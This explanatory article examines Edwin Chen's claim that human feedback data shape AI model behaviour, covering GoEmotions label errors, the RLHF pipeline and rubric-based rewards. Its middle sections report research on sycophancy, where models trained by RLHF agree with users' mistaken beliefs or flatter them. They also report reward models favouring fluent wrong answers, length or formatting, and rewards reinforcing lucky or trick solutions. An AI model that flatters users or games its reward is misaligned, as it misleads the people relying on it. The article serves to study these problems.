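# Edwin Chen on how human feedback data shapes the behavior of AI models

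## Edwin Chen's first argument: bad labels and engagement metrics, 2020 to 2022

Human feedback data are judgments that people make, such as whether a comment is hateful or which of two chatbot answers is better. Developers train AI models on thousands or millions of them. Edwin Chen, founder and chief executive of the data company Surge AI, has argued since 2020 that a model can be no better than these judgments. He first argued this about classifiers, which sort text or images into categories, and later about chatbots.

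Chen studied mathematics and linguistics at MIT and spent about a decade working on content moderation and recommendation systems at Google, Facebook and Twitter. In *Surge* (2020), the post that announced his company, he recalled waiting three months for 10,000 rows of labeled text and finding that half the labels were spam. He started Surge that year with a couple of million dollars of his savings, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor. Surge recruits and tests raters (also called labelers or annotators), who label data or judge a model's answers. It sells their work to AI developers, at first mostly as labeled datasets and later also as comparisons of chatbot answers, evaluations and simulated environments for training AI agents. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Surge reported $1.2 billion in revenue for 2024, and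 it charges between 1.5 and 10 times as much as its competitors. Chen therefore has a direct financial interest in his thesis, because Surge can sell expensive labels more easily if cheap ones look bad.

### Labels, objectives and proxies

A label is the answer a rater attaches to an example. Chen described a typical case to Diebold, in *5 Q's for Edwin Chen, CEO of Surge AI*, a September 2022 interview for the Center for Data Innovation. A company has 100,000 tweets and wants a program that finds hate speech, so it asks people to mark which tweets contain any. Training then adjusts the program to raise a number, its objective function. For a simple classifier that number is

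Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is a tweet, yᵢ is the rater's label for it, and p is the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. The truth about the tweet appears nowhere in the formula. If a rater calls a friendly tweet hateful, the classifier scores higher by calling it hateful too. Random slips partly cancel out over a large dataset. A mistake that raters make every time they meet a certain word does not cancel, and the classifier learns it as a rule.

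A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for what the developer really wants, as clicks stand in for the quality of a social media feed. A company can count clicks without error and still train the wrong system, because it is measuring the wrong thing. Chen's complaint about feeds is therefore separate from his complaint about bad labels, which are wrong answers to the right question, though he tends to treat them as one.

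### The founding essay

Both complaints appear in Surge AI's *The AI Bottleneck*, which has Chen's byline but no date. An earlier version survives as a repost on the website of another company, gotcha!, under the title *We Need New Infrastructure for the Next AI Revolution*. The repost is dated October 28 and went up on October 31, 2020, so the earlier version almost certainly dates from late October 2020.

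Chen began by noting that computing had become cheaper and models much stronger in the four years since the program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had written a blog post that reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. Yet online shops still recommended a second toaster to people who had just bought one, and social media companies could not keep inflammatory posts out of their feeds. He attributed these failures to the data, which had not improved along with the models. Engineers had far better tools for training networks than in 2016, but no better tools for capturing human judgment.

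Chen argued that companies trained their feeds on clicks and engagement because those were the easiest data to get. People click on conspiracy theories that they would not, if asked, want in their feed. Facebook's stated aim was to connect friends and family, but a model that maximizes likes and interactions learns to spread whatever produces them, including clickbait, misinformation and abuse. Chen wanted the objective function to include human judgments of quality, and pointed out that Google Search already used human evaluation to test changes. In *Surge* he wrote that he had built evaluation platforms at YouTube and Twitter and used them to move recommendations away from clickbait. He published no before-and-after figures in either place, so this half of the argument rests on a plausible mechanism and his own experience at the companies.

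His main example of mislabeling was a tweet full of swearing that its writer meant as encouragement. He wrote that a typical rater spots the three swear words and marks the tweet as toxic. The 2020 version also includes a comment about Senator John McCain that contains no profanity but expresses malice through sarcastic quotation marks and names like "McTraitor". Raters without the cultural background miss the malice. A classifier trained on both kinds of error would flag friendly swearing and miss abuse that contains no profanity. Chen later told Diebold that many of the toxicity models Surge had examined were "merely profanity detectors".

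The usual way to handle unreliable raters is to ask several and take the majority answer. Chen denied that majority votes of low-skill workers could teach a machine to recognize anything as subtle as hate speech. He gave no calculation, but a simple one supports him. If three raters judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces misunderstandings that most raters share. Raters who are each right 70 percent of the time reach 78 percent by voting, but on an unfamiliar idiom, where each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, voting lowers accuracy to 35 percent.

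Chen asked for raters who understand the problem. He also asked for a way for them to talk to the engineers, since instructions never cover every case. They might leave unclear whether a cartoon character counts as a face, or whether quoting hate speech is itself hate speech. The second request implies that some "wrong" labels come from an unclear question rather than a bad rater.

### The GoEmotions audit

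The essay had examples but no measurements. In July 2022, Surge AI supplied a measurement using GoEmotions, a Google dataset of 58,000 Reddit comments, each labeled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Surge had tried to train a model on the dataset and got poor results. It then took 1,000 comments at random and asked its own raters whether the original emotion was reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. A blog index lists Chen as the author of the post, *30% of Google's Emotions Dataset is Mislabeled*, and he gave Diebold the same account.

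The 95 percent margin of sampling error on that figure is 1.96 × √(0.308 × 0.692 / 1000), or about 3 percentage points either way. This margin does not account for any mistakes by Surge's raters.

Some of the errors are hard to dispute. The dataset labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." as love, and "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval, the last of which Chen could explain only as careless labeling. By comparison, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter put the average error rate across ten commonly used datasets at 3.4 percent.

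Chen blamed two features of Google's method. First, the raters saw each comment alone, without the forum it came from or the post it answered. "His traps hide the fucking sun" makes sense only to a reader who knows that it comes from a bodybuilding forum and that traps are shoulder muscles. Second, the raters all lived in India, so they could not be expected to know American politics, slang or Reddit's running jokes. Chen's post calls them "non-fluent", but it also quotes Google's statement that they were native English speakers, so his complaint was really about cultural familiarity.

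The audit cannot show how much each cause contributed. Measuring that would take a further experiment, such as showing the same Indian raters the missing context. The post also suggests that the errors explain failings in Google's toxicity detector and Gmail's spam filter, but gives no evidence that Google trained either product on GoEmotions.

### How well the audit holds up

Google's team had been more careful than Chen's phrase for its raters, "warm bodies", implies. Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020), in *GoEmotions*, assigned three raters from a pool of 82 to each comment, and added two more whenever the first three had no label in common. Raters could choose several emotions, select neutral if unsure, or mark a comment as too difficult. At least two raters shared a label on 94 percent of comments. Alon and Ko (2021), in *GoEmotions*, Google's post announcing the release,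 cited that figure as high agreement. The figure somewhat overstates agreement, because the two extra raters gave difficult comments a second chance at a shared label. Three or more raters agreed on only 31 percent of comments.

Agreement among raters is a weak answer to Chen, because raters who all misread the same idiom will agree with each other. Demszky and colleagues anticipated the objection about India and cited research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that research concerned tone of voice, so it is weak evidence that raters would understand a written joke like "Hi dying, I'm dad!" They also warned users that the choice of raters probably affected the labels. Google does not appear to have replied to the audit.

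One weakness of the audit is that Surge's raters judged existing labels instead of labeling the comments afresh. The post also doesn't give the number of raters per comment or how often they agreed. A fairer test would have mixed Google's labels with new ones and hidden which was which. *Digital Guardians*, a 2025 study of German newspaper comments, illustrates one reason for such a test. An AI model disputed 314 hate-speech labels, and three people relabeled those comments blind. They agreed with the model's correction about 64 percent of the time and with the original label the rest of the time.

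Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, came close to the fairer test. They showed American raters GoEmotions comments with two sets of labels, Google's and GPT-4's, in random order and without naming the source. Raters scored each set from 1, totally inaccurate, to 7, totally accurate. Google's labels scored 3 or below in 25 percent of ratings, against 14 percent for GPT-4's. The sample left out comments on which the two sets matched exactly, but those were only about a tenth, so the omission changes little. (It also favored rare emotions, which may matter more.)

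The independent evidence shows that many GoEmotions labels are doubtful, but it does not support Chen's stronger claim that about 30 percent are severely wrong. Only 8 percent of the ratings for Google's labels were "totally inaccurate", and 16 percent fell in the bottom two steps of the scale.

These American raters, though familiar with the culture, also disagreed with one another. Across the three datasets in the study, when all three raters of a comment felt confident about its emotion, they preferred the same set of labels only 40.5 percent of the time. Coin flips would give 25 percent.

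### One correct label or several

Part of the trouble is that a piece of text may have no single correct emotion label. In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski looked up how Google's raters had labeled "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five people gave five different answers. One chose excitement and joy, another gratitude, and another approval and relief. Google kept any label that at least two raters chose, so the official answer became approval, even though three of the five had not picked it.

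*Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reports on 1,001 descriptions of events that people wrote about a named emotion, so the writer's own emotion was on record. With the emotion word removed, individual readers chose the wrong emotion 27.8 percent of the time for male writers and 23.6 percent for female writers. A majority vote of five readers lowered those rates only modestly, to 23.4 and 18.2 percent. An error rate near a quarter can therefore arise without any carelessness. The Next Web's *Scathing study exposes Google's harmful approach to AI development* (2022), a press reaction from the week of the audit, blamed the task, arguing that no rater could do it properly without context.

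Hiring better raters does not remove the problem either. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), three expert raters, all women in their mid-twenties, read the full text before labeling and still disagreed substantially.

Chen recognized this at least for toxicity. He told Diebold that people hold different views of what is toxic, and that a toxicity dataset should "capture the range of human preferences" without favoring one political group. The audit counts a rater's disagreement with a label as evidence of error, while this remark treats disagreement as information worth keeping. The two positions are compatible if some labels are wrong on any reasonable reading, as with the repulsive children, and others are one of several reasonable readings. Chen did not offer a rule for telling the two kinds apart, and the 308 errors may well include both.

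His broader claim, that the data define the model, has held up better for classifiers than the exact error rate has. In *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, Öhman and Koufakou (2026) trained a classifier with separate outputs for different emotion datasets and ran it on the same 2,765 texts. The output trained on GoEmotions labeled 7.6 percent of the texts as fear, while the output trained on another dataset, BRIGHTER, labeled 70.8 percent that way. Much of that gap reflects how common the fear label was in each training set, and the two outputs ranked the texts in nearly the same order. For surprise, the outputs for some datasets differed even in which texts they identified as expressing it.

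The benefits of cleaning the labels are less certain. When Niu and colleagues trained a small language model only on the 39 percent of GoEmotions comments where GPT-4 shared at least one label with Google's raters, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) rose from 0.578 to 0.620 on test comments filtered the same way. On the original test set it fell from 0.472 to 0.442, though average recall, the share of each emotion's examples that the model finds, rose on both. Which model looks better depends partly on whose labels are used to score them. Chen had told Diebold something similar, that bad labels spoil the evaluation as well as the training.

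All of this concerns programs that choose from a fixed list of categories. A chatbot writes its own sentences, and raters who compare two of its answers weigh accuracy, tone and usefulness in a single choice. Neither the essay nor the audit tested whether raters' blind spots carry over to chatbots.

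## How raters' choices become model behavior: Chen's account of RLHF, 2022 to 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Surge AI published two guides to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that human raters would probably prefer. The longer guide names no author. *An Illustrated Guide to Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* ends with a short biography of Chen, so he probably wrote it. Neither guide is dated, but both mention ChatGPT, so they must have come out after its release. Both describe the same four steps.

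### The four steps

The first step is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The longer guide shows why this is not enough. Surge asked the original GPT-3 to write an email to the user's mother, wishing her a merry Christmas and asking how dad was doing. GPT-3 continued with a list of other things to do, such as finishing the Christmas shopping and watching the Grinch, whereas a model trained with RLHF wrote the email. GPT-3's list was a reasonable prediction because, on the web, a line like that appears more often in a to-do list than as a request followed by the email.

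The second step is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write commands along with ideal answers and the model learns to imitate the answers. Imitation alone might well have produced the Christmas email, so the example illustrates the whole procedure but doesn't show what raters' judgments add to it.

In the third step, the model generates answers, people judge them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score that reflects those judgments. In the illustrated guide, a rater can either score a single answer on a fixed scale or rank two or more answers to the same prompt. Scores can record that every answer is bad, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. Rankings avoid that problem but don't record how much better the winner was. Developers who collect that information may not use all of it. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning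 from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's early account of the method, Bai, Jones and colleagues let raters mark the strength of each preference, then dropped the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

In the fourth step, reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training adjusts the model so that its answers score higher. The reward model stands in for the raters, so the model can score higher by exploiting any mistake they make consistently.

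### From votes to probabilities

Two standard formulas make Chen's thesis precise, though neither guide includes them. Developers usually fit the reward model so that the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers predict how often raters choose A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

As with the classifier's objective function, truth does not appear in the formula. It affects the scores only if it affects what raters choose.

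Reinforcement learning then raises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model's original behavior. A number β sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the ideal result, which real training only approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose answer A is polished but wrong, and answer B is plain but right. If 70 percent of casual raters pick A, its reward lead is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β at 0.5 and equal starting odds, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4, so the model gives A about 84 percent of the time. If only 10 percent of expert raters pick A, the model trained on their choices gives A about 1 percent of the time.

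| Raters | Share choosing A | Reward lead of A | Model gives A (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All casual | 70% | +0.85 | 84% |
| One third expert | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Half expert | 40% | −0.41 | 31% |
| All expert | 10% | −2.20 | 1% |

If a fraction e of the raters are experts, A receives 0.7 − 0.6e of the choices. A larger share of experts therefore reduces A's lead, but B earns the higher reward only when experts make up more than a third of the pool.

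These percentages are invented, and the outcome also depends on the training settings. With β at 1, the model would give A 70 percent of the time, as often as casual raters chose it. With β at 0.1, it would give A more than 99.9 percent of the time. A model can therefore give polished answers much more often than its raters chose them. The result also depends on how often the model gave A before this training. A model that started at only 5 percent would reach 22 percent in the first case, not 84.

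Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this argument in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth. Under weak optimization, sycophancy grows if agreeing answers earn more reward on average than correcting ones. Majority support for the agreeing answers does not always produce that gap, because the size of the majority in each comparison also matters. If 60 percent of raters favor the agreeing answer in nine comparisons but 99 percent reject it in a tenth, the agreeing answers earn slightly less reward on average than the correcting ones.

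### Surge's claim and Anthropic's raters

The formulas show how poor judgments could spoil a model, but not how often they do. In an unsigned and undated case study of its work for Anthropic, Surge AI wrote that language models are "remarkably sensitive" to low-quality data, and that such data often sets developers back by years. It added that more advanced models need raters with skills in fields such as law, medicine and programming. According to the case study, Anthropic had tried several other labeling platforms and struggled to get the quality it needed. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan called Surge "an excellent partner" in a testimonial.

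This testimony comes from a vendor and includes no measurements of Anthropic's data or models before and after the switch. It is therefore evidence that the customer was satisfied, but it doesn't show how large the effect was.

Kaplan was also an author of the 2022 Anthropic paper, which took a different approach. Bai and colleagues recruited raters through the online platforms Mechanical Turk and Upwork. They let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful for the effort as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They did select raters by the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that people who wrote interesting conversations would also judge answers well. When they made that selection, about 20 people had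 produced roughly 80 percent of the data.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with these raters on about 63 percent of comparisons, where chance would give 50 percent. Yet the reward model scored 86 percent on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, against a reported human average of 75 percent. The largest reward model's choices also matched the researchers' slightly more often than the raters' did, probably because the raters' random errors partly cancel out, as they do when training a classifier. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that models are extremely sensitive to noisy data.

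Mistakes that come from habits raters share do not cancel out when their ratings are combined. Raters often preferred answers with links that did not work, although Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. Anyone can catch a dead link by clicking on it, so the raters' mistake came more from not checking than from lacking expertise.

Bai and colleagues also reported a case similar to the polished wrong answer in the worked example. They compared two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested a web search. The other fluently explained that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win (the real numbers are 538 and 270). The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and they suspected that the reward model failed partly because it had been trained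 only on answers written by models.

### Do raters' habits reach the model?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Anthropic collected for the 2022 paper. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using only these features predicted the raters' choices 71.3 percent of the time, about as well as a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of winning. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

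The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction without explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the error above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored them lower 45 percent of the time. Human raters without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The researchers made the test deliberately severe by picking each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

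Whether Chen's remedy works depends partly on why raters reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons. A rater may share the user's mistake, in which case expertise should help. Or the rater may find agreement more supportive, and an expert could feel the same way. The researchers also conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as Anthropic's raters did. If so, having someone other than the prompt's writer judge the answers would be a simple partial fix, but the researchers did not test it.

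They tested whether a reward model's preferences change behavior. For each of many prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. They then had a chatbot generate several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the chatbot generated more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

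#### Length and formatting

Length is an older example. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong correlation between length and reward in 4,000 answers scored by a reward model trained on Anthropic's data. Longer answers can be better, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the model rewarded length itself. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled test in *From Lists to Emojis*. They removed every example containing lists from a dataset of AI-judged comparisons, then added pairs in which the answer with a list always won. These pairs made up just 0.7 percent of the data, but the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51 to 77.5 percent. For bold text it rose from 57.5 to 88 percent. Chatbots trained on the biased reward models' judgments then used more lists and bold text.

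This is the best support for Surge's word "sensitive", although the added pairs, unlike random mistakes, all pointed the same way.

Recent work suggests that the length problem has changed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes the length bias in human preferences as "consistent but modest" and found that length alone did not separate winning answers from losing ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compares five reward models on grade-school math problems. The older model chose the correct solution 83.7 percent of the time when that solution was wordy, but 49.5 percent when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise.

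Correcting the reward model afterward can cause new problems. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. This is a reason to fix biased judgments at the source, as Chen recommends, although the experiment did not test better raters.

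#### Two challenges from late 2026

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished deserved agreement with a user from undeserved agreement. They measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena (a public leaderboard later renamed LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user was right.

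The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favored the less agreeable answer. This fits Chen's view that a developer's choice of raters matters. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and instructions, and Community Alignment sought people with diverse values, not subject experts.

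Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preference judgments are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three sycophancy tests, one of which was introduced in a 2022 paper that Chen coauthored. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92 percent of the sycophancy they would show after preference training.

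Sharma and colleagues found a hint of this in 2023, when Claude 2 showed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. The result weakens the idea that raters' choices cause most sycophancy. It is weaker evidence against Chen's broader claim about data, because supervised fine-tuning also depends on the examples a developer selects. Yang and colleagues did not compare skilled raters with unskilled ones, so their study doesn't show how much using skilled raters would help.

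### Raters who contradict themselves

All of this assumes that raters have preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, tested that assumption on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they scored the harmfulness of prompts. They looked for pairs of ratings that the same person had given to nearly the same thing, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20 percent of pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36 percent were. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

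In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, a difference that would not appear if rating errors canceled out. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts.

Filtering does not necessarily make the verdicts better. Someone who rates every prompt near 100 will look consistent, so the measure may favor severe raters over careful ones. The measure also uses only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

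Their results suggest that hiring better people may not fix inconsistent ratings, since demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little or none of the inconsistency. Surge says it selects raters for skill in a subject, which is different from these traits, but medical knowledge, for example, does not give a rater a stable opinion of a greeting.

### Whose preferences should count

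The worked example assumed that B was right. Many comparisons have no right answer, and in those, experts and casual raters can disagree without either group being mistaken. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles a rater can play.

Under "extension", raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, and used agreement with its researchers to help choose raters. Under "evidence", raters supply information the developer lacks, about facts or a community's beliefs. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 paper in this category. Under "authority", raters help decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, as a small legislature would.

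Each role calls for different people. A developer needs raters with medical knowledge to check a drug dosage, but a sample of the community to learn whether a song lyric is offensive. In the second case, removing raters who disagree would distort the result. Coyne would give politically controversial questions to a representative group with real authority, and leave matters of style mostly to the developer. Chen's case for using raters with good taste is weaker than his case for using raters with knowledge, because someone has to decide whose taste is good. He acknowledged part of this in 2022, when he said toxicity data should reflect a range of views.

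Coyne proposes collecting judgments of accuracy, offensiveness and style separately, from different raters. A single choice between two chatbot answers mixes these judgments together. With separate judgments, a developer could rely mostly on experts for facts without also giving them control over questions of value. The developer would still have to decide how much each judgment should count when they conflict, for instance when the more accurate answer is also the more offensive one.

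## Expert raters and detailed rubrics in place of simple rankings, 2025 to 2026

By 2025, Chen had moved from asking whether a label is right to asking what makes an answer excellent. In *The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, an episode of Lenny's Podcast from December 2025, he imagined training a model to write an eight-line poem about the moon. A careless developer would check only that the answer is a poem, has eight lines and contains the word "moon". A dull poem can pass all three checks. Chen would ask whether the poem surprises the reader, uses subtle imagery and teaches something about moonlight. He added that a good answer might be a haiku about moonlight on water, but a haiku normally has three lines, so it would fail the request for eight. This is a reason to keep the simple checks, even though they are not enough.

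### How Surge selects its raters

Chen said Surge collects "thousands of signals" on its workers, including their keystrokes, response speed and reviews of their work. He compared the system to Google Search, which has to remove spam and broken pages as well as find the best page. Surge similarly removes the worst raters, then looks for the people best at a particular kind of task, since someone who writes good poetry may write poor technical documentation. It also trains models on its workers' output and checks whether the models improve.

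That last check is the most convincing, because a better model is what the customer is paying for. But Surge still has to judge whether a model's poems have improved, and if it relies on other raters for that, it has to know that those raters are good. Even large developers find it hard to tell whether a model has improved. According to the episode notes for Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Surge AI Edwin Chen on Why Frontier Labs Are Diverging* (2025), Chen described a leading laboratory whose models got worse for 6 to 12 months without anyone knowing. On Lenny's Podcast, he gave no figures for how much Surge's selection improves a model.

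Many data companies judge raters by how often they agree with each other. A common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means that raters agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more than they would by chance. Surge published an introduction to the measure in January 2022, according to a Plushcap listing. By September 2025, Chen was arguing on the Weights & Biases podcast Gradient Dissent that agreement between raters fails as a measure for complex tasks such as poetry and math.

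Suppose five people check a difficult proof and only one, a specialist, notices the flaw. A company that drops raters who disagree with the majority will drop the specialist. With poems, low agreement may mean only that the raters have different tastes. Agreement is still useful for narrow questions, such as whether a poem has eight lines.

### From imitation to simulated workplaces

Chen compares the stages of chatbot training to ways people learn. He likens supervised fine-tuning to copying a master, and RLHF to writing 55 essays and hearing which one somebody liked most. Rubrics and verifiers came next. Rubrics list explicit criteria for grading an answer, and verifiers are programs or models that check whether an answer is correct. Chen compares these to getting graded, with detailed feedback on where you went wrong.

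The newest method puts the model in a simulated workplace, which developers call a reinforcement learning environment. Chen's example is a startup with emails, Slack messages and a codebase, where Amazon's cloud service goes down and the model has to work out what to do. The reward might depend on passing software tests, or on writing a report that correctly describes what happened. He said each method complements the earlier ones, much as a writer learns from reading, practice and criticism.

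His comparison with graded work slightly overstates how much feedback rubrics give a model. In the main published experiments, training combines the criteria into a single reward, which reflects how well the answer did overall but not which criteria it failed.

Chen also wants training to consider how a model reaches an answer. A model may fail 50 times and then get the right number by luck, or find a trick that produces it. A reward that checks only the number would reinforce both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, makes the same criticism of right-or-wrong rewards. It describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning that a check of the final answer would not catch. One of Chen's own examples has this weakness. He suggested rewarding a model on a financial task if cell B22 of its spreadsheet contains the correct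 profit figure, regardless of how the model got it.

Most of the evidence that training in simulated workplaces works comes from Surge itself. In an unsigned post from June 2026, Surge AI reported that training in its simulated company raised the score of GLM 4.6, an openly available model, by 11.4 percentage points on new tasks in that company. The model also gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests, so some of what it learned was useful beyond the simulation.

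### Grading two answers with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The reward is the share of available points the answer earns.

Surge's June 2026 post has a request that shows how this works. A user asks how to get the last three characters of each filename, and explains that the aim is to extract the file extensions. Three characters are enough for "report.pdf" but not for "photo.jpeg". Suppose answer A provides clearly explained code that takes the last three characters, while answer B provides unexplained code that takes everything after the final dot. With invented weights, the grading might look like this:

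| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts extensions of any length | 5 | No | Yes |
| Warns that extensions vary in length | 3 | No | No |
| Code runs without errors | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the code | 1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | **4/12 = 0.33** | **8/12 = 0.67** |

A ranking would record only that B won, while the rubric also records by how much and shows that neither answer corrected the user's misunderstanding.

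If the first criterion is replaced with "Returns the last three characters", A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.25, so the useless answer wins. Surge warns that such a rubric would train the model to follow a user's wording at the expense of the user's goal. So a rubric still depends on human judgment, but most of it now comes from the person who writes the criteria.

### A better checklist is still a checklist

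Chen told Lenny's Podcast that some AI companies judge a poem by "robotically" checking off instructions, while those with more taste realize that quality does not reduce to checkboxes. Yet he also listed rubrics among Surge's products. In June 2026 he told Every (2026), a media company, that some models had started putting a metaphor in every sentence, and that he suspected a scoring system somewhere was awarding points for literary language. He was guessing about other companies' training, but a rubric with the criterion "uses vivid imagery" could easily have this effect.

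Surge's answer is to write better criteria. These cover implicit and subjective requirements as well as explicit ones, and are meant to capture what the user wants. This works well for a staff schedule, where a good answer is one that satisfies all the constraints, but it is less clear that it works for a poem. Only 6 percent of the prompts in the training set that Surge described in June 2026 involved creative writing, compared with 39 percent for business writing and 22 percent for scheduling.

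Besides adding up points, Gunjal and colleagues tested a partial solution in which an AI judge saw the whole rubric and gave a single score. This worked best overall, perhaps because the judge could weigh the criteria differently for each answer. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether an answer is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question, much as Chen would expect.

Some judgment may be easier to demonstrate than to write down. *Can AI Learn Good Judgment?* (2026), published by Every, describes an attempt to build an AI copy editor modeled on the company's editor in chief, Kate Lee. Style guides could teach a model the rules Lee could state, but not how she decided when two rules conflicted. Every has since trained models on 30,027 of her past suggestions. This method is imitation, the oldest in Chen's sequence, and its use here supports his view that rubrics do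 not make the earlier methods obsolete.

So Chen only partly resolves the tension. Rubrics can enforce the minimum requirements and many of the finer ones, but judging his moon poem still requires a good reader to compare whole poems, which is RLHF with better raters.

### Do rubrics train better models?

Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, a competitor of Surge, so their results are independent of Chen's company, though Scale also sells training data. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions, each with a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria that an AI model wrote using a reference answer as a guide. They tested it on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than one trained on an AI judge's ratings from 1 to 10.

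The same AI judge, GPT-4o mini, scored the answers in training and in this test, so part of the gain could come from learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. But a similar model trained on science questions also did 7 percent better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where that skill does not help.

A second experiment separated the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

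| Basis of the reward | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

The rubric alone raised the score by about 8 points, as did the reference answer alone, and using both raised it by 12. With rubrics written by doctors, the score was 34.8 percent, slightly lower than with AI-written rubrics based on reference answers. Expert knowledge therefore seems to help, but an expert may not need to write the rubric. A model trained to imitate expert answers, without a rubric, scored only 20.4 percent.

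In a separate comparison, labeling the rubric criteria by importance made little difference. The model scored 38.8 percent without the labels and 37.2 percent with them.

#### Meta's experiment with Surge's experts

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how well models follow complicated instructions. Meta, where most of the researchers worked, hired Surge to write the test's 1,645 prompts and their rubrics. For a separate training experiment, Surge's experts also wrote prompts and thousands of example rubrics, and judged whether answers met particular criteria.

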